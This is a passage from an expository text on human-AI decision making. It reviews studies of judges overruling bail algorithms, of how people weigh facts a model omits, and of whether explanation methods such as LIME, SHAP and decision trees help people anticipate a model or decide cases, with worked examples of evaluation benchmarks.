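A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, however well she predicts it, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. They couldn't observe this rate because some of those 83 had stayed in jail. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could extrapolate from judges who had released nearly everyone below a given score.

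The misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was, on average, 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Ten per cent of judges did better than the algorithm and the rest did worse. Nearly 70 per cent of judges overruled it no better than they would have by flipping a coin.

The better and worse judges used the algorithm's own features similarly and overruled it at similar rates, but they seem to have used other facts differently. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the concerns the officer noted, which predict more. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed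 more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

The personal consequences of a decision also affect how often judges follow an algorithm. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges followed detention recommendations much more often just before they faced re-election, with little change in misconduct. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges can point to the recommendation if a decision turns out badly. Judges may therefore follow an algorithm even when they believe it is wrong.

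Research on other professions also gives mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which managers who often overruled a hiring algorithm ended up with worse employees. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova cite a 2010 study of shop managers who improved on an automatic ordering system by considering costs it left out, such as the cost of handling goods in the store.

### Predictive facts and the right weight

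The hotline trial and the bail study made different comparisons, so their findings could both be true of the same people. Grimon and Mills showed that workers did better with a score than without one, while Angelova and colleagues showed that most judges with a score did worse than the score alone. The bail study conflicts instead with the house-price experiment, in which people with extra facts beat the model.

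The experiments differed partly in how much the extra facts added. Knowing about the bathrooms and finish improved predictions considerably in the house-price experiment, and the AI in the hiring experiment lacked the most important feature. In the New York apartment experiments, the six features that the two-feature model ignored added little, since the eight-feature model gave the same rounded prices for the ordinary apartments. People who could see those features were still less accurate than the model.

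Even a predictive fact can also make people's estimates worse if they give it too much weight. Suppose a model values a house at $200,000 using data that leaves out its excellent finish, which adds $30,000 to the value implied by the features the model uses. If the model makes no other error, the right estimate is $230,000. The table shows what happens when someone adjusts by more or less than $30,000.

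| Adjustment | Final estimate | Remaining error | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $30,000 | – |
| Half the right amount | $215,000 | $15,000 | −75% |
| The right amount | $230,000 | $0 | −100% |
| Twice the right amount | $260,000 | $30,000 | 0% |
| Three times the right amount | $290,000 | $60,000 | +300% |

Giving a fact half its proper weight keeps three-quarters of the benefit, while giving it double weight loses all of it. More generally, let *k* be the weight a person gives the fact, with 1 as the right weight, and let σ_u be the typical size of its true effect. If the person's adjustments also contain unrelated noise of typical size σ_n, they reduce the average squared error only when

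σ_n² < *k*(2 − *k*)σ_u²

This assumes that the model's other errors are unrelated to the fact and the noise. At the right weight, the person beats the model as long as the noise is smaller than the fact's true effect. At double weight, the right-hand side is zero, so any noise makes the person worse than the model. An out-of-state address that predicts almost nothing has a tiny σ_u, and a harsher mood after someone else's arrest is pure noise, so the worse judges' adjustments easily fail this test.

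People can also give outside facts too little weight by averaging. If someone values the house at $230,000 because of its finish and then averages that with the model's $200,000, they get $215,000, which includes only half of their adjustment for the finish. The participant who started from the model's price and adjusted it for the missing features used a better method. A fixed weight of advice can't make this adjustment, because how far someone should move from the model's price depends on whether they know something important about that particular house.

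People need to see outcomes to learn how much weight to give knowledge that the table leaves out. Holstein and colleagues showed their participants 12 sale prices before the test. A judge who detains a defendant, however, never learns whether that person would have come back to court, so the judge can detain people for a bad reason for years without seeing any resulting mistakes.

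## What explanations add to anticipating the model

People who saw only the labels of the CoAX models later matched those models on 58 to 68 per cent of test cases. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave other participants explanations of the same models, so comparing the groups shows how much explanations help people anticipate a model.

Participants with explanations guessed the model's label for each training case twice before seeing it, first from the row alone and then with the explanation. In each session, they then labelled 18 test cases with the explanation in view and 18 without it. The test screens did not show the model's label, but the explanations still described how the model had reached it.

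### With the explanation on the screen

The table shows how often people chose the model's label, with gains in percentage points over the group that saw only outputs.

| Table | Output alone | Importance shown | Gain | Attribution shown | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 68.4% | 80.1% | +11.7 | 85.8% | +17.4 |
| Forest Cover Type | 58.0% | 61.7% | +3.7 | 94.7% | +36.7 |
| Wine Quality | 61.3% | 65.4% | +4.1 | 83.8% | +22.5 |

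The gain from attribution was statistically reliable for all three tables, while the gain from importance was reliable only for Adult Income. Attribution beat importance by 33 points for forest, 18 for wine and 5.7 for Adult Income, and the Adult Income gap was not reliable. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe attribution as marginally better than importance, which fits only the Adult Income result.

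The two explanations differ only in that importance scores leave out the negative contributions and don't show the direction of the others. For incomes, participants may have been able to work out the directions themselves, since most people expect more education to count toward higher pay. Few people know which way hillside shade counts, which could be why importance scores helped so little with forests.

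The very high score for forests may also reflect how the researchers calculated the attributions. They used SHAP for Forest Cover Type and LIME for the other two tables. SHAP's contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near the case, and this sum can point to a different label than the model's, so someone who added up LIME's bars perfectly would still sometimes be wrong. In simulations that used one kind of model throughout, LIME's attributions helped simulated participants less than SHAP's. The human data can't isolate this effect, because Forest Cover Type also had a different model from the other two tables.

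### Adding up the bars

In the think-aloud study, every student who saw attributions came to use a strategy the researchers call attribution sum. They judged whether the bars toward one label outweighed the bars toward the other. Most looked only at the longest bars unless the result was close, when they also considered the short ones. One student just counted which colour appeared more often.

The wine below comes from one of the study's test screens. The screens showed bars without numbers, so the contribution values here are invented. The example also omits the screens' bar for other factors.

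| Feature | Value | Attribution (plus = toward Type 2) | Importance | Remembered direction | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar taint | 0.58 | −0.5 | 0 | Type 1 | 0 |
| SO2 | 53 | −0.1 | 0 | Type 1 | 0 |
| pH | 3.4 | −0.2 | 0 | Type 1 | 0 |
| Sulphates | 0.76 | +0.3 | 0.3 | Type 1 (wrong) | −0.3 |
| Alcohol | 12 | +0.8 | 0.8 | Type 2 | +0.8 |
| Sum | | +0.3 | | | +0.5 |

The attributions add up to +0.3, so someone who sums them answers Type 2. Comparing only the two longest bars, alcohol and vinegar taint, gives the same answer. Counting bars gives Type 1, because three of the five point that way.

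Some students who saw only importance scores also tried to add them up. They had to remember from earlier wines which way each feature counted, as in the last two columns. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write the chance of answering Type 2 as

P(Type 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ζ × sum))

where ζ sets how strongly a given sum sways the person. With ζ at 2.8, the average they fitted, the person in the table answers Type 2 with a probability of 80 per cent despite being wrong about sulphates. If they were right about sulphates but wrong about alcohol, the sum would be −0.5 and the probability 20 per cent. An error about the longest bar is therefore much more costly than an error about a short one.

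The same formula gives only 70 per cent for someone who sees the full attributions. The person with importance scores is more certain because their screen leaves out the evidence for Type 1.

Importance scores omit contributions against the prediction, so every visible bar supports the label that the participant is trying to guess. Someone who knew this and was sure that strong wines tend to be Type 2 could have answered from the alcohol bar alone. But the tutorial described the bars only as the importance of each value, and one student, P12, weighed them against each other as if some supported one label and some the other.

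### Matching with the help of importance scores

Other students used importance scores to decide which features to compare with remembered cases, a strategy the researchers call salient-features categorization. People who see only outputs tend to settle on the same few features, but these students used different features for different cases. One student, P7, relied on alcohol and sulphates for one wine, and on vinegar taint and alcohol for another.

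An explanation could correct a mistake described earlier, in which a person who attends only to alcohol and sulphates misjudges a wine with an extreme vinegar taint. An importance score would draw their attention to vinegar taint the first time it mattered. They would still have to work out which label it favoured, and the wines they had already seen might not help if none had a high taint. An attribution bar would show them immediately which label it favoured.

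A few students matched cases by their importance scores and ignored the values in the row. P6 thought a wine was Type 1 if vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, and Type 2 otherwise. This is a mistake because a feature can be equally important in two cases but push them toward different labels. Alcohol may have equally long importance bars for a 12 per cent wine, because it is strong, and a 9.4 per cent wine, because it is weak. Someone who compares only the bars will treat the two wines as alike.

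### People who go back to the row

In the larger experiment, when people were shown importance scores, summing was the strategy that best fitted their answers in 37 to 39 per cent of sessions, depending on the table. Matching on the features important for the case fitted best in 18 to 37 per cent, and matching on importance scores alone in 3 to 7 per cent. In the remaining 22 to 35 per cent, people seemed to ignore the scores and use sensitive-features categorization, the same strategy as people who had never seen an explanation.

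The think-aloud study suggests why. P10 used the importance scores a lot at first, but gave up on them because "sometimes it was wrong anyway". This was fairly reasonable, since the scores helped so little with the wine and forest data.

Participants who were given attributions appeared to sum them whenever they were visible. Once the attributions disappeared, only 32 to 65 per cent kept summing, using contributions they remembered or guessed. The rest went back to sensitive-features categorization.

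Among people who saw importance scores, those who summed them matched the model reliably more often than those who ignored them, for all three tables. People who matched on the important features did not reliably outperform those who ignored the scores for any table. However, the researchers used the same answers to classify people and to score their accuracy. The summing formula tends to give the model's label, so someone who usually gives that label will tend to fit the formula. Careful participants may also have been more likely to sum. The comparison therefore doesn't show that teaching people to sum would help them as much.

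The published measures of fit also leave room for doubt. Lower is better on both NLL and BIC. When people saw attributions, the CoAX formulas had a lower NLL than a small neural network (0.31 against 0.43), but the network had a lower BIC (21.3 against 25.7). The paper nevertheless prints CoAX's BIC in bold as the best. That BIC may be wrong, because it implies five fitted settings for each person and the summing strategy has only three. With three, CoAX's BIC would be 19.8, lower than the network's.

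### Reading the answer off the explanation

People can often find the model's label by adding up the signed contributions, without knowing anything about the model. If the screen labeled the features A to E and hid the feature values, the contributions for the wine above would still add up to +0.3, which gives Type 2. High accuracy with attributions in view may therefore reflect only people's ability to read the contributions and add them up.

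In the usual forward simulation test, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, a person sees a case with its explanation and predicts the model's output. Hase and Bansal argued in 2020 that many explanations make this trivial because they reveal the output. Their own LIME screens included the model's predicted output, so participants never saw an explanation of a record whose label they had to predict.

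A computer experiment supports the objection. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a simple learning algorithm to predict a model's labels from cases and their explanations. The algorithm needed very few examples to learn to find the label in an explanation. With LIME explanations, it was right 94.2 per cent of the time after 16 training examples and 100 per cent after 100. With Anchors, which explain a prediction by an if-then rule, the figures were 89.2 and 94.7 per cent.

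The paper compares the program's LIME results with the 81.9 per cent reported for people in Hase and Bansal's study. But the program could see explanations of the new records, which those people couldn't see in the forward test, so the gap doesn't measure how badly people read explanations.

The CoAX results also fit the objection. Importance scores helped little with the wine and forest data, while attributions, which add direction, helped a great deal. In the CoAX simulations, participants shown attributions were as accurate after one training case as after 13. This follows from the formula, because a simulated participant who adds up the bars on the screen doesn't use memory.

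Outside an experiment, the screen usually shows the model's label alongside the explanation, so people gain nothing by working out the label from the explanation's bars. Reading the explanation correctly is still useful for understanding why the model gave that label. But an explanation helps people anticipate the model only if they learn something from it that applies to cases they haven't seen explained.

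### After the explanation disappears

The CoAX test cases without explanations measure this kind of learning. The table compares people who had seen explanations with the group that never saw any.

| Table | Output alone | Trained with importance | Difference | Trained with attribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 68.4% | 73.7% | +5.3 | 79.7% | +11.3 |
| Forest Cover Type | 58.0% | 58.6% | +0.6 | 56.6% | −1.4 |
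| Wine Quality | 61.3% | 69.1% | +7.8 | 66.7% | +5.4 |

In the main text, Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that people trained with either explanation significantly outperformed those who never had one, which they take as a sign of sustained learning. They add that significance varies by table. The tests in their appendix give much weaker support, because only one of the six differences above, the 7.8 points for importance on Wine Quality, is statistically significant.

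The result for forests is the clearest sign that people were reading the explanation. When the attribution bars disappeared, participants' accuracy fell from 94.7 to 56.6 per cent, no better than that of people who had never seen an explanation. People who had seen attributions kept about a quarter of their 22.5-point gain on Wine Quality and about two-thirds of their gain on Adult Income, perhaps because people easily remember that marriage and education count toward a high income. People trained with importance scores on wine did slightly better without the scores than with them, though this difference wasn't reliable.

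People may have learned something that the tests failed to detect. Averaged over the three tables, both kinds of training left people about five points ahead. If the random assignment followed its planned ratio, each table had about 16 people without explanations, 32 with attributions and 64 with importance scores. A test on groups this small can easily miss a real difference of five points. The larger importance groups may also be why a gain of 7.8 points was significant when a gain of 11.3 points with attributions was not.

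Some of those five points may have causes other than the explanations. Participants with explanations answered every training case twice, which may have made them study the cases more closely. They could also keep learning during the test, because they could use the attributions on half the test cases to work out labels that the screen didn't show. The researchers also seem to have asked them extra screening questions about the bars and turned away those who failed, so the groups with explanations may have been more careful to begin with.

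Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to measure this kind of learning. Their students took a test, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then retook the test. On income records, accuracy rose by 11.3 points with LIME (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 20), with the forward and counterfactual tests combined. The four other explanation methods produced gains of 0.3 to 5.3 points on these records, none of them reliable.

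Those smaller gains suggest that practice alone accounts for at most a few of LIME's 11 points. But the LIME result probably comes from only three or four people, since 39 test sittings covered ten combinations of data and explanation. It was also one of ten comparisons across income records and film reviews. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look this convincing about 13 per cent of the time. When the researchers combined the two kinds of data and analysed each test separately, LIME's gain was 5.7 points in the forward test and 5.3 in the counterfactual test, and neither was reliable.

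### Rules and weights

An attribution applies to one case, so a person has to piece together the model's general behaviour from many of them. In their companion study, Rawshan and colleagues tested explanations that stay the same for every case, which people could in principle memorise. One group saw a decision tree, in which each branch depends on whether one feature is above or below a cut-off. Another group saw a weight for each feature. To use the weights, they had to multiply each one by the feature's value and add up the results. A third group saw a mixture of both.

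Both explanations gave the model's label for 90 per cent of the cases, so someone who applied them perfectly would have matched the model 90 per cent of the time. When people with decision trees could see the tree, they matched the model on 78.7 per cent of mushrooms and 74.8 per cent of wines. When they couldn't, they scored 63.9 per cent on both. People with weights scored 65.6 per cent on mushrooms when they could see the weights. Hiding the weights made no significant difference for either table, but the researchers reported only differences with p below 0.005, so there may have been a smaller drop.

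Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people internalise weights more easily than rules. The wine results support this, because with no explanation in view, people who had learned from weights scored about eight points higher than people who had learned from trees. The mushroom results are less convincing, because people with weights in view did little better than people whose tree was hidden. Since the weights hardly helped when visible, hiding them could not lower scores much, whether or not people had internalised them.

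The tutorial may also have given the weights group an advantage on wine. In the version printed in the paper, participants read that a high vinegar taint usually makes a wine Type 1 unless alcohol or sulphates are also high. They could remember this shortcut and use it on every trial that showed no explanation, even if they had forgotten the weights.

Rules are harder to remember partly because each step depends on the one before. To follow a path through a three-level tree from memory, a person must remember three features and three cut-offs. If they have an independent 90 per cent chance of recalling each of the six, they have a 53 per cent chance of recalling the whole path. A mistake at the top sends them into the wrong half of the tree, although they may still reach the right label by luck.

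Rough knowledge of the weights can be enough to anticipate the model's prediction. In a think-aloud study with 24 students, some did no multiplication and remembered only which way the main features counted. One knew that low vinegar taint, low pH and high alcohol meant Type 2. Exact calculation from memory was less reliable. Participant P11 was confident of remembering all the weights, while P3 remembered only the first.

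The study had no group that saw only outputs, so it is unclear whether weights helped people on the hidden trials or trees held them back. Someone who half-remembers a tree's cut-off might do worse than someone who matches new wines to earlier ones. The participants were also a select group, since another 300 people failed the screening questions.

In a second session, participants saw the model's label for a case and tried to reverse it by changing one feature as little as possible. This required predicting the label of a case that didn't exist yet, so they couldn't just read the answer off a chart. For wines, participants given weights succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time and those given trees 26.8 per cent. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant.

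People given trees made smaller changes, probably because they moved a value just past a cut-off they had seen or remembered. But the tree only approximates the model, so its cut-offs aren't exactly where the model's label changes. Simulated people who used this method with the tree in view reversed the tree's label for 61.3 per cent of wines but the model's label for only 33.2 per cent. Someone can therefore learn an explanation thoroughly and still mispredict the model on cases close to a cut-off.

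## What explanations add to deciding the case

Feature attributions help people anticipate a model's label while the bars are on the screen. Whether they also help people judge the case is less clear, and a short argument suggests that they can't help much:

1. A feature-based explanation comes from a calculation that uses only the row, the model and its output.
2. Someone who knew the model completely could do that calculation themselves, so the explanation would tell them nothing new about what is true of the case.
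3. Anyone else learns something about the model, but can spot a mistake this way only if they know something about the task that the model gets wrong.

Suppose a strong wine has a high vinegar taint, the wine model labels it Type 2, and the attribution shows that alcohol outweighed every other feature. A person who has the model's formula could have worked this out already, but a person without it learns that the model favours strong wines. To conclude that the label is wrong, they would also have to know that this much vinegar spoils even a strong wine.

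### An ideal decision-maker gains nothing

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a version of this argument for an ideal decision-maker. This person knows how likely each true outcome is for every row and always takes the action with the highest expected score. If *x* is the row, *ŷ* the model's output and *z* the explanation, then *z* is a function of *x* and *ŷ*, and

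R(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = R(*x*, *ŷ*)

where R is the ideal decision-maker's average score given the information in brackets. Any rule for using *z* could start by calculating *z* from *x* and *ŷ*, so having *z* on the screen can't raise the best possible score.

By the same reasoning, if the row contains everything the model uses, the ideal decision-maker doesn't need the model's prediction either, because they already know the chance of each outcome for that row. Yet real people priced apartments much more accurately with a model's predictions than without them, so the proof can't show that explanations are useless to real people. It does show that an explanation of this kind can only help someone make better use of information they already have. Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept this, and say that anyone who expects explanations to help is assuming that people don't extract everything from the row.

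An attribution can direct a person's attention to a model's mistake. Suppose a record has 12 features and a person has time to consider four. If the model gave far too much weight to one odd value, an attribution that lists the four largest contributions will include it, whereas a person who picked four features at random would see it only one time in three. But an attribution can also direct attention away from the mistake. If the model wrongly ignored a feature, as the two-feature apartment formula ignored the number of bedrooms, the attribution shows no bar for that feature, and a person who reads only the bars will miss it too.

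### What the person has to know

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) examine what people need to know to benefit from an explanation. They distinguish understanding what is true of a case, understanding what the model predicts, and recognising when the model is wrong. They say a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin measured all three. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, guessed what the AI would predict, and followed or rejected its predictions. Whether they followed or rejected a prediction gives some indication of whether they recognised the AI's errors.

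Using causal diagrams, Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that an explanation derived only from the model can help people understand what it predicts. But once people can see the prediction, the explanation can't help them find the right answer or recognise an error unless they know something about the task. Their example is an alien who sorts news articles without understanding human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but can't tell whether that association is correct.

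People can use two kinds of knowledge to judge an explanation. They may know which features are relevant, and so distrust a prediction that depends on an irrelevant one. They may also know whether a feature should make an outcome more or less likely. Someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely has reason to doubt a model that predicts rearrest because a defendant is well educated.

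At the other extreme, a person who already knows the right answer needs only the model's label to tell whether it is wrong. Explanations should therefore be most useful to people in between, who know roughly how the features relate to the outcome but can't decide the case on their own.

The proof by Chen, Feng and colleagues assumes that the output already gives the best answer the model can provide. A bare label gives that answer but doesn't show how close the decision was. In the previous section, the contributions for one wine added up to +0.3 in favour of Type 2. If the contributions are in log-odds and the model starts from even odds, a total of +0.3 means a probability of 57 per cent, while +1.5 would mean 82 per cent. Someone who adds up the bars can tell a close decision from a clear one without knowing anything about wine. This wouldn't change the answer of a person with no prior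 view, since both totals favour Type 2. But a person who leans toward Type 1 could sensibly overrule the model more often when the decision is close. A confidence score would give the same information with less work.

People can also learn about the task from a model. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. The word is a clue because people who invent a review of a Chicago hotel are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who works this out can use it on later reviews. Similarly, a novice might learn from a series of attributions that sulphates matter to the quality of wine, although they would also learn the model's mistakes.

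### Incomes with the feature names hidden

Chen, Feng and colleagues tested how much task knowledge matters with 242 Americans, who judged whether eight people earned more than $50,000. Each profile gave only an age and a level of education. Half described people in their mid-twenties with a master's degree, and half people in their late forties who had left education after middle school. Participants saw a prediction and were told which of the two features had been more important to it. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves.

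The 106 participants who saw the features called A and B agreed with 71 per cent of the predictions, while the 136 who saw the real names agreed with 54 per cent. People who couldn't judge the prediction mostly accepted it, as the theory suggests.

Seventy of the participants who saw the real names believed that education mattered more than age and that both raised income. The table shows how often they agreed with each kind of prediction.

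| Prediction | Feature shown as important | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's education | Education | 90.7% |
| Fits the person's education | Age | 83.6% |
| Contradicts the person's education | Age | 25.0% |
| Contradicts the person's education | Education | 22.1% |

When the prediction fitted the person's education, showing education as the reason instead of age raised agreement by 7 points (p = 0.017). When the prediction contradicted the person's education, the choice of reason changed agreement by only 3 points. Changing the prediction itself changed agreement by about 60 to 70 points. These participants therefore judged predictions mainly by whether they matched their own view, and only slightly by the reason given.

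The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped anyone catch a mistake, because it measured agreement and the invented profiles had no true incomes. Every participant also saw an explanation.

### Explanations that contain new information

Some explanations use information beyond the row, the model and its output. For example, a similar past case with its true outcome gives a person information about the world as well as the model. This is probably why people in the think-aloud study rejected wrong predictions more often with similar cases than with attributions.

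Guo, Ustun and Hullman compared several kinds of explanation for a medical decision based on hospital records and chest X-rays. They calculated how well an ideal decision-maker could do with each explanation alone. Similar cases would help more than attributions from LIME or SHAP, but every explanation would help much less than the patient's data, so a doctor would still have to study the patient.

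Chen, Feng and colleagues also suggest adding past outcomes to feature-based explanations, by reporting how often the model has been right when a particular feature was important. For example, a wine screen could show that the model has been right on only 60 per cent (an invented figure) of the wines for which vinegar taint had the longest bar. People could use this figure without knowing anything about vinegar.

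### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also change people's decisions by making a prediction more convincing, whether or not it is right. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some participants saw only the model's label, while others also saw a heatmap that highlighted words at random. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, people with the random heatmap accepted the label more often and made better decisions.

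Random highlighting helped these participants because it led them to follow the model more, and the model was consistently more accurate than they were. It can't help anyone find a mistake. With a model less accurate than the participants, the same heatmap would probably have made their decisions worse.

In a 2021 experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, people answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

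### Room for improvement on 100 cases

To see how much an explanation could contribute, suppose a person and a model each judge 100 cases with two possible labels.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 50 | 15 |
| Person wrong | 25 | 10 |

The person alone scores 65 and the model alone scores 75. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 90, because at least one answer is right in 90 cases.

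Now suppose the person scores 72 when they see only the model's output. An explanation could raise that to 75 by persuading them to follow the model every time, even if it contained no useful information. To get above 75, they would have to overrule the model mostly on cases where it is wrong. They could get above 90 only by rejecting some answers that they and the model both gave. An explanation might lead them to reread the row and reject such an answer, but they would have no disagreement with the model to alert them to the mistake.

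Even with the best explanation, a score of 90 may be impossible. The person and the model disagree on 40 cases, and to score 90 the person must recognise who is right on every one. If those 40 cases all look alike, the person does best by following the model each time. The model is right on 25 of them, so the person scores 75. The ordinary apartments that the model mispriced posed much the same problem.

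Suppose instead that someone could sort the disagreements into two kinds by looking at the row:

| Kind of disagreement | Cases | Model right | Person right | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 15 | 5 | 10 | Keep own answer |
| Unfamiliar | 25 | 20 | 5 | Follow the model |

The best policy now gets 80 cases right, including the 50 on which both were right from the start, 10 familiar cases and 20 unfamiliar ones. The other ten points would require information that the row doesn't contain.

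### The rational benchmark

Guo and colleagues (2024) use this kind of calculation to judge how well people work with a model. Their rational baseline is the expected score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the model or always following the person. In the example, the baseline is 75, and a team that scores higher achieves complementary performance. Their rational benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the row and both answers, then chooses one of the answers. In the example, the benchmark is 80.

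An explanation calculated from the row and the output can help a person move from 72 toward the benchmark of 80, but it can't raise the benchmark unless it leads them to improve on their own first answer.

Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from the benchmark into discrimination loss, described earlier, and reliance loss, which comes from switching to the model too often or too rarely. The table shows two people who both score 72.

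| | Hesitant person | Readier person |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, out of 40 disagreements | 15 | 25 |
| Switches to a right answer | 11 | 16 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 4 | 9 |
| Score | 72 | 72 |
| Best expected score with that many switches | 74 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 6 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 2 | 8 |

With only 15 switches, the best policy is to use them all on unfamiliar cases. The model is right on 80 per cent of those, which gives 12 correct answers. The person is right on about two of the ten unfamiliar cases where they don't switch, and on ten familiar ones. Together with the 50 cases that both had right, this makes 74. (Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the benchmark's lead over the baseline, which is 5 here, so that they can compare different tasks.)

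The hesitant person would gain most from learning that the model is more accurate than they are, which doesn't require explaining individual predictions. The readier person already switches as often as they should, but needs help recognising familiar cases.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school experiment and found that people's losses came almost entirely from switching answers on the wrong questions, although the original researchers had emphasised over-reliance. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. In the hotel-review experiment, the benchmark was barely above the model's own score, so hardly any explanation could have produced complementary performance. Participants who learned the model's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow the model than those who saw a real heatmap.

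Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to tabular data from Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton's 2021 experiment on rearrest. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the model's output and people who saw it from the start. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

Researchers have to estimate the benchmark, which is hard when nearly every row is unique. If they treat each of the 40 disagreements above as its own kind, the ideal decision-maker appears to know every answer and the benchmark comes out at 90. Grouping similar rows gives a lower, more cautious estimate. Guo and colleagues treated each row separately for their main results and report that grouping supported the same conclusions.

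### What a piece of information is worth

Later work extends the benchmark to measure the value of any piece of information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a new signal *V* could improve on decisions *D* that someone has already made:

value of *V* given *D* = R(*D*, *V*) − R(*D*)

In the 100 cases, the person's answers (*D*) score 65 on their own. An ideal decision-maker who also has the model's labels (*V*) but doesn't see the rows would follow the model whenever the two disagree and score 75, so the model's labels add 10 points. The person's answers add nothing to the model's labels, because a decision-maker who can't tell one disagreement from another would always follow the model. (Both results assume that the figures are the same for each label.) The person's 15 extra correct answers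 help only when something in the row shows where to expect them.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise argues that the combined value of the human's and the AI's information is usually what matters for AI assistance, rather than the AI's value alone. Suppose a new model is right on 80 of the 100 cases, including all 65 that the person gets right. It is five points more accurate than the old model, but the person gets no case right that it gets wrong. The best score with either model is therefore 80.

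Guo, Wu and colleagues used their measure to design an explanation called ILIV-SHAP. Unlike ordinary SHAP, it shows how the features affect the value that the prediction adds to people's own decisions. Calculating it requires past human decisions and true outcomes, so it contains information that a person couldn't derive from the row and the model.

In an online experiment, people who saw both ILIV-SHAP and ordinary SHAP improved more over their error rate when working alone than people who saw only ordinary SHAP or no explanation. This is encouraging evidence for explanations that include past outcomes. But that group saw two explanations, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra material.

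Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend that researchers measure three quantities when they evaluate an explanation. The first is how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from seeing the features, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is. In their medical example, this gain was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without the features. If the gain is tiny, no explanation can help much, and researchers can find that out before they recruit anyone. Next, they should estimate how much of the gain people already achieve without the explanation. Finally, they should run an experiment to measure how much the explanation improves people's decisions.

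### What to compare an explanation with

That experiment needs an output-alone group, as the meal experiments showed. Without one, researchers can mistake harm for a benefit. Suppose the person in the 100 cases scores 65 with no model, 72 with the output alone and 70 with an explanation. Adding the explanation made their decisions worse, but a researcher who compared the 70 only with the 65 would report a gain of five points.

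Other questions require other comparisons.

| Compare people who see an explained output with | To measure |
|---|---|
| People with no model | The joint effect of the output and the explanation |
| People who see the output alone | The effect of adding the explanation, including any persuasion |
| People who see the output with a random explanation | The effect of what the explanation contains |
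| The model working alone | Whether the person improves on the model |

Few experiments make all four comparisons. Researchers probably leave out the random explanation most often, and without it they can't tell whether an explanation informed people or just made them more willing to agree with the model.

### Rearrest and income with and without explanations

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared predictions shown with explanations to predictions shown alone, using two standard tabular datasets. Half of the 300 online workers judged whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years, and the other half judged whether people in census records had incomes above $88,000 (the usual $50,000 threshold, adjusted for inflation). Within each half, 50 people saw no prediction, 50 saw the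 model's prediction alone and 50 saw the prediction with an if-then rule from Anchors.

Each participant judged 10 practice cases and 50 test cases, and learned the right answer after each one. The two possible answers were correct equally often. The model was right on about 84 per cent of the income cases and 69 per cent of the rearrest cases.

For incomes, people who saw only the model's prediction were more accurate than people with no model (p < 0.01), as were people who saw the prediction with an explanation (p < 0.001). The difference between the two groups that saw predictions was not reliable (p = 0.28). The researchers note that without the group that saw only the prediction, it would have been reasonable but wrong to infer that explanations had improved people's decisions.

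For rearrest, the three groups did not differ reliably (p > 0.75 for every comparison). There was less room for improvement, since people with no model were already right on 63.7 per cent of cases and would have gained only about five points by always following the model's predictions.

People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones on both tables, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Explanations didn't detectably improve that ability, and they didn't make people follow the model more often overall. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the model on their cases. Ten of those 14 saw the output alone, and four saw explanations.

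Explanations may have affected how people described their reasoning. Among those whose comments the researchers could classify, 34 of 75 people with explanations mentioned using the AI, compared with 21 of 75 people with predictions alone. This analysis was exploratory, and what people report doing can differ from what they do.

The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit but not against a small one. Individual scores varied by roughly ten points, so with 50 people in each group, the difference between two groups' averages has a margin of error of about four points. If an explanation raised the average score from 72 to 75, the experiment could easily have failed to detect it.

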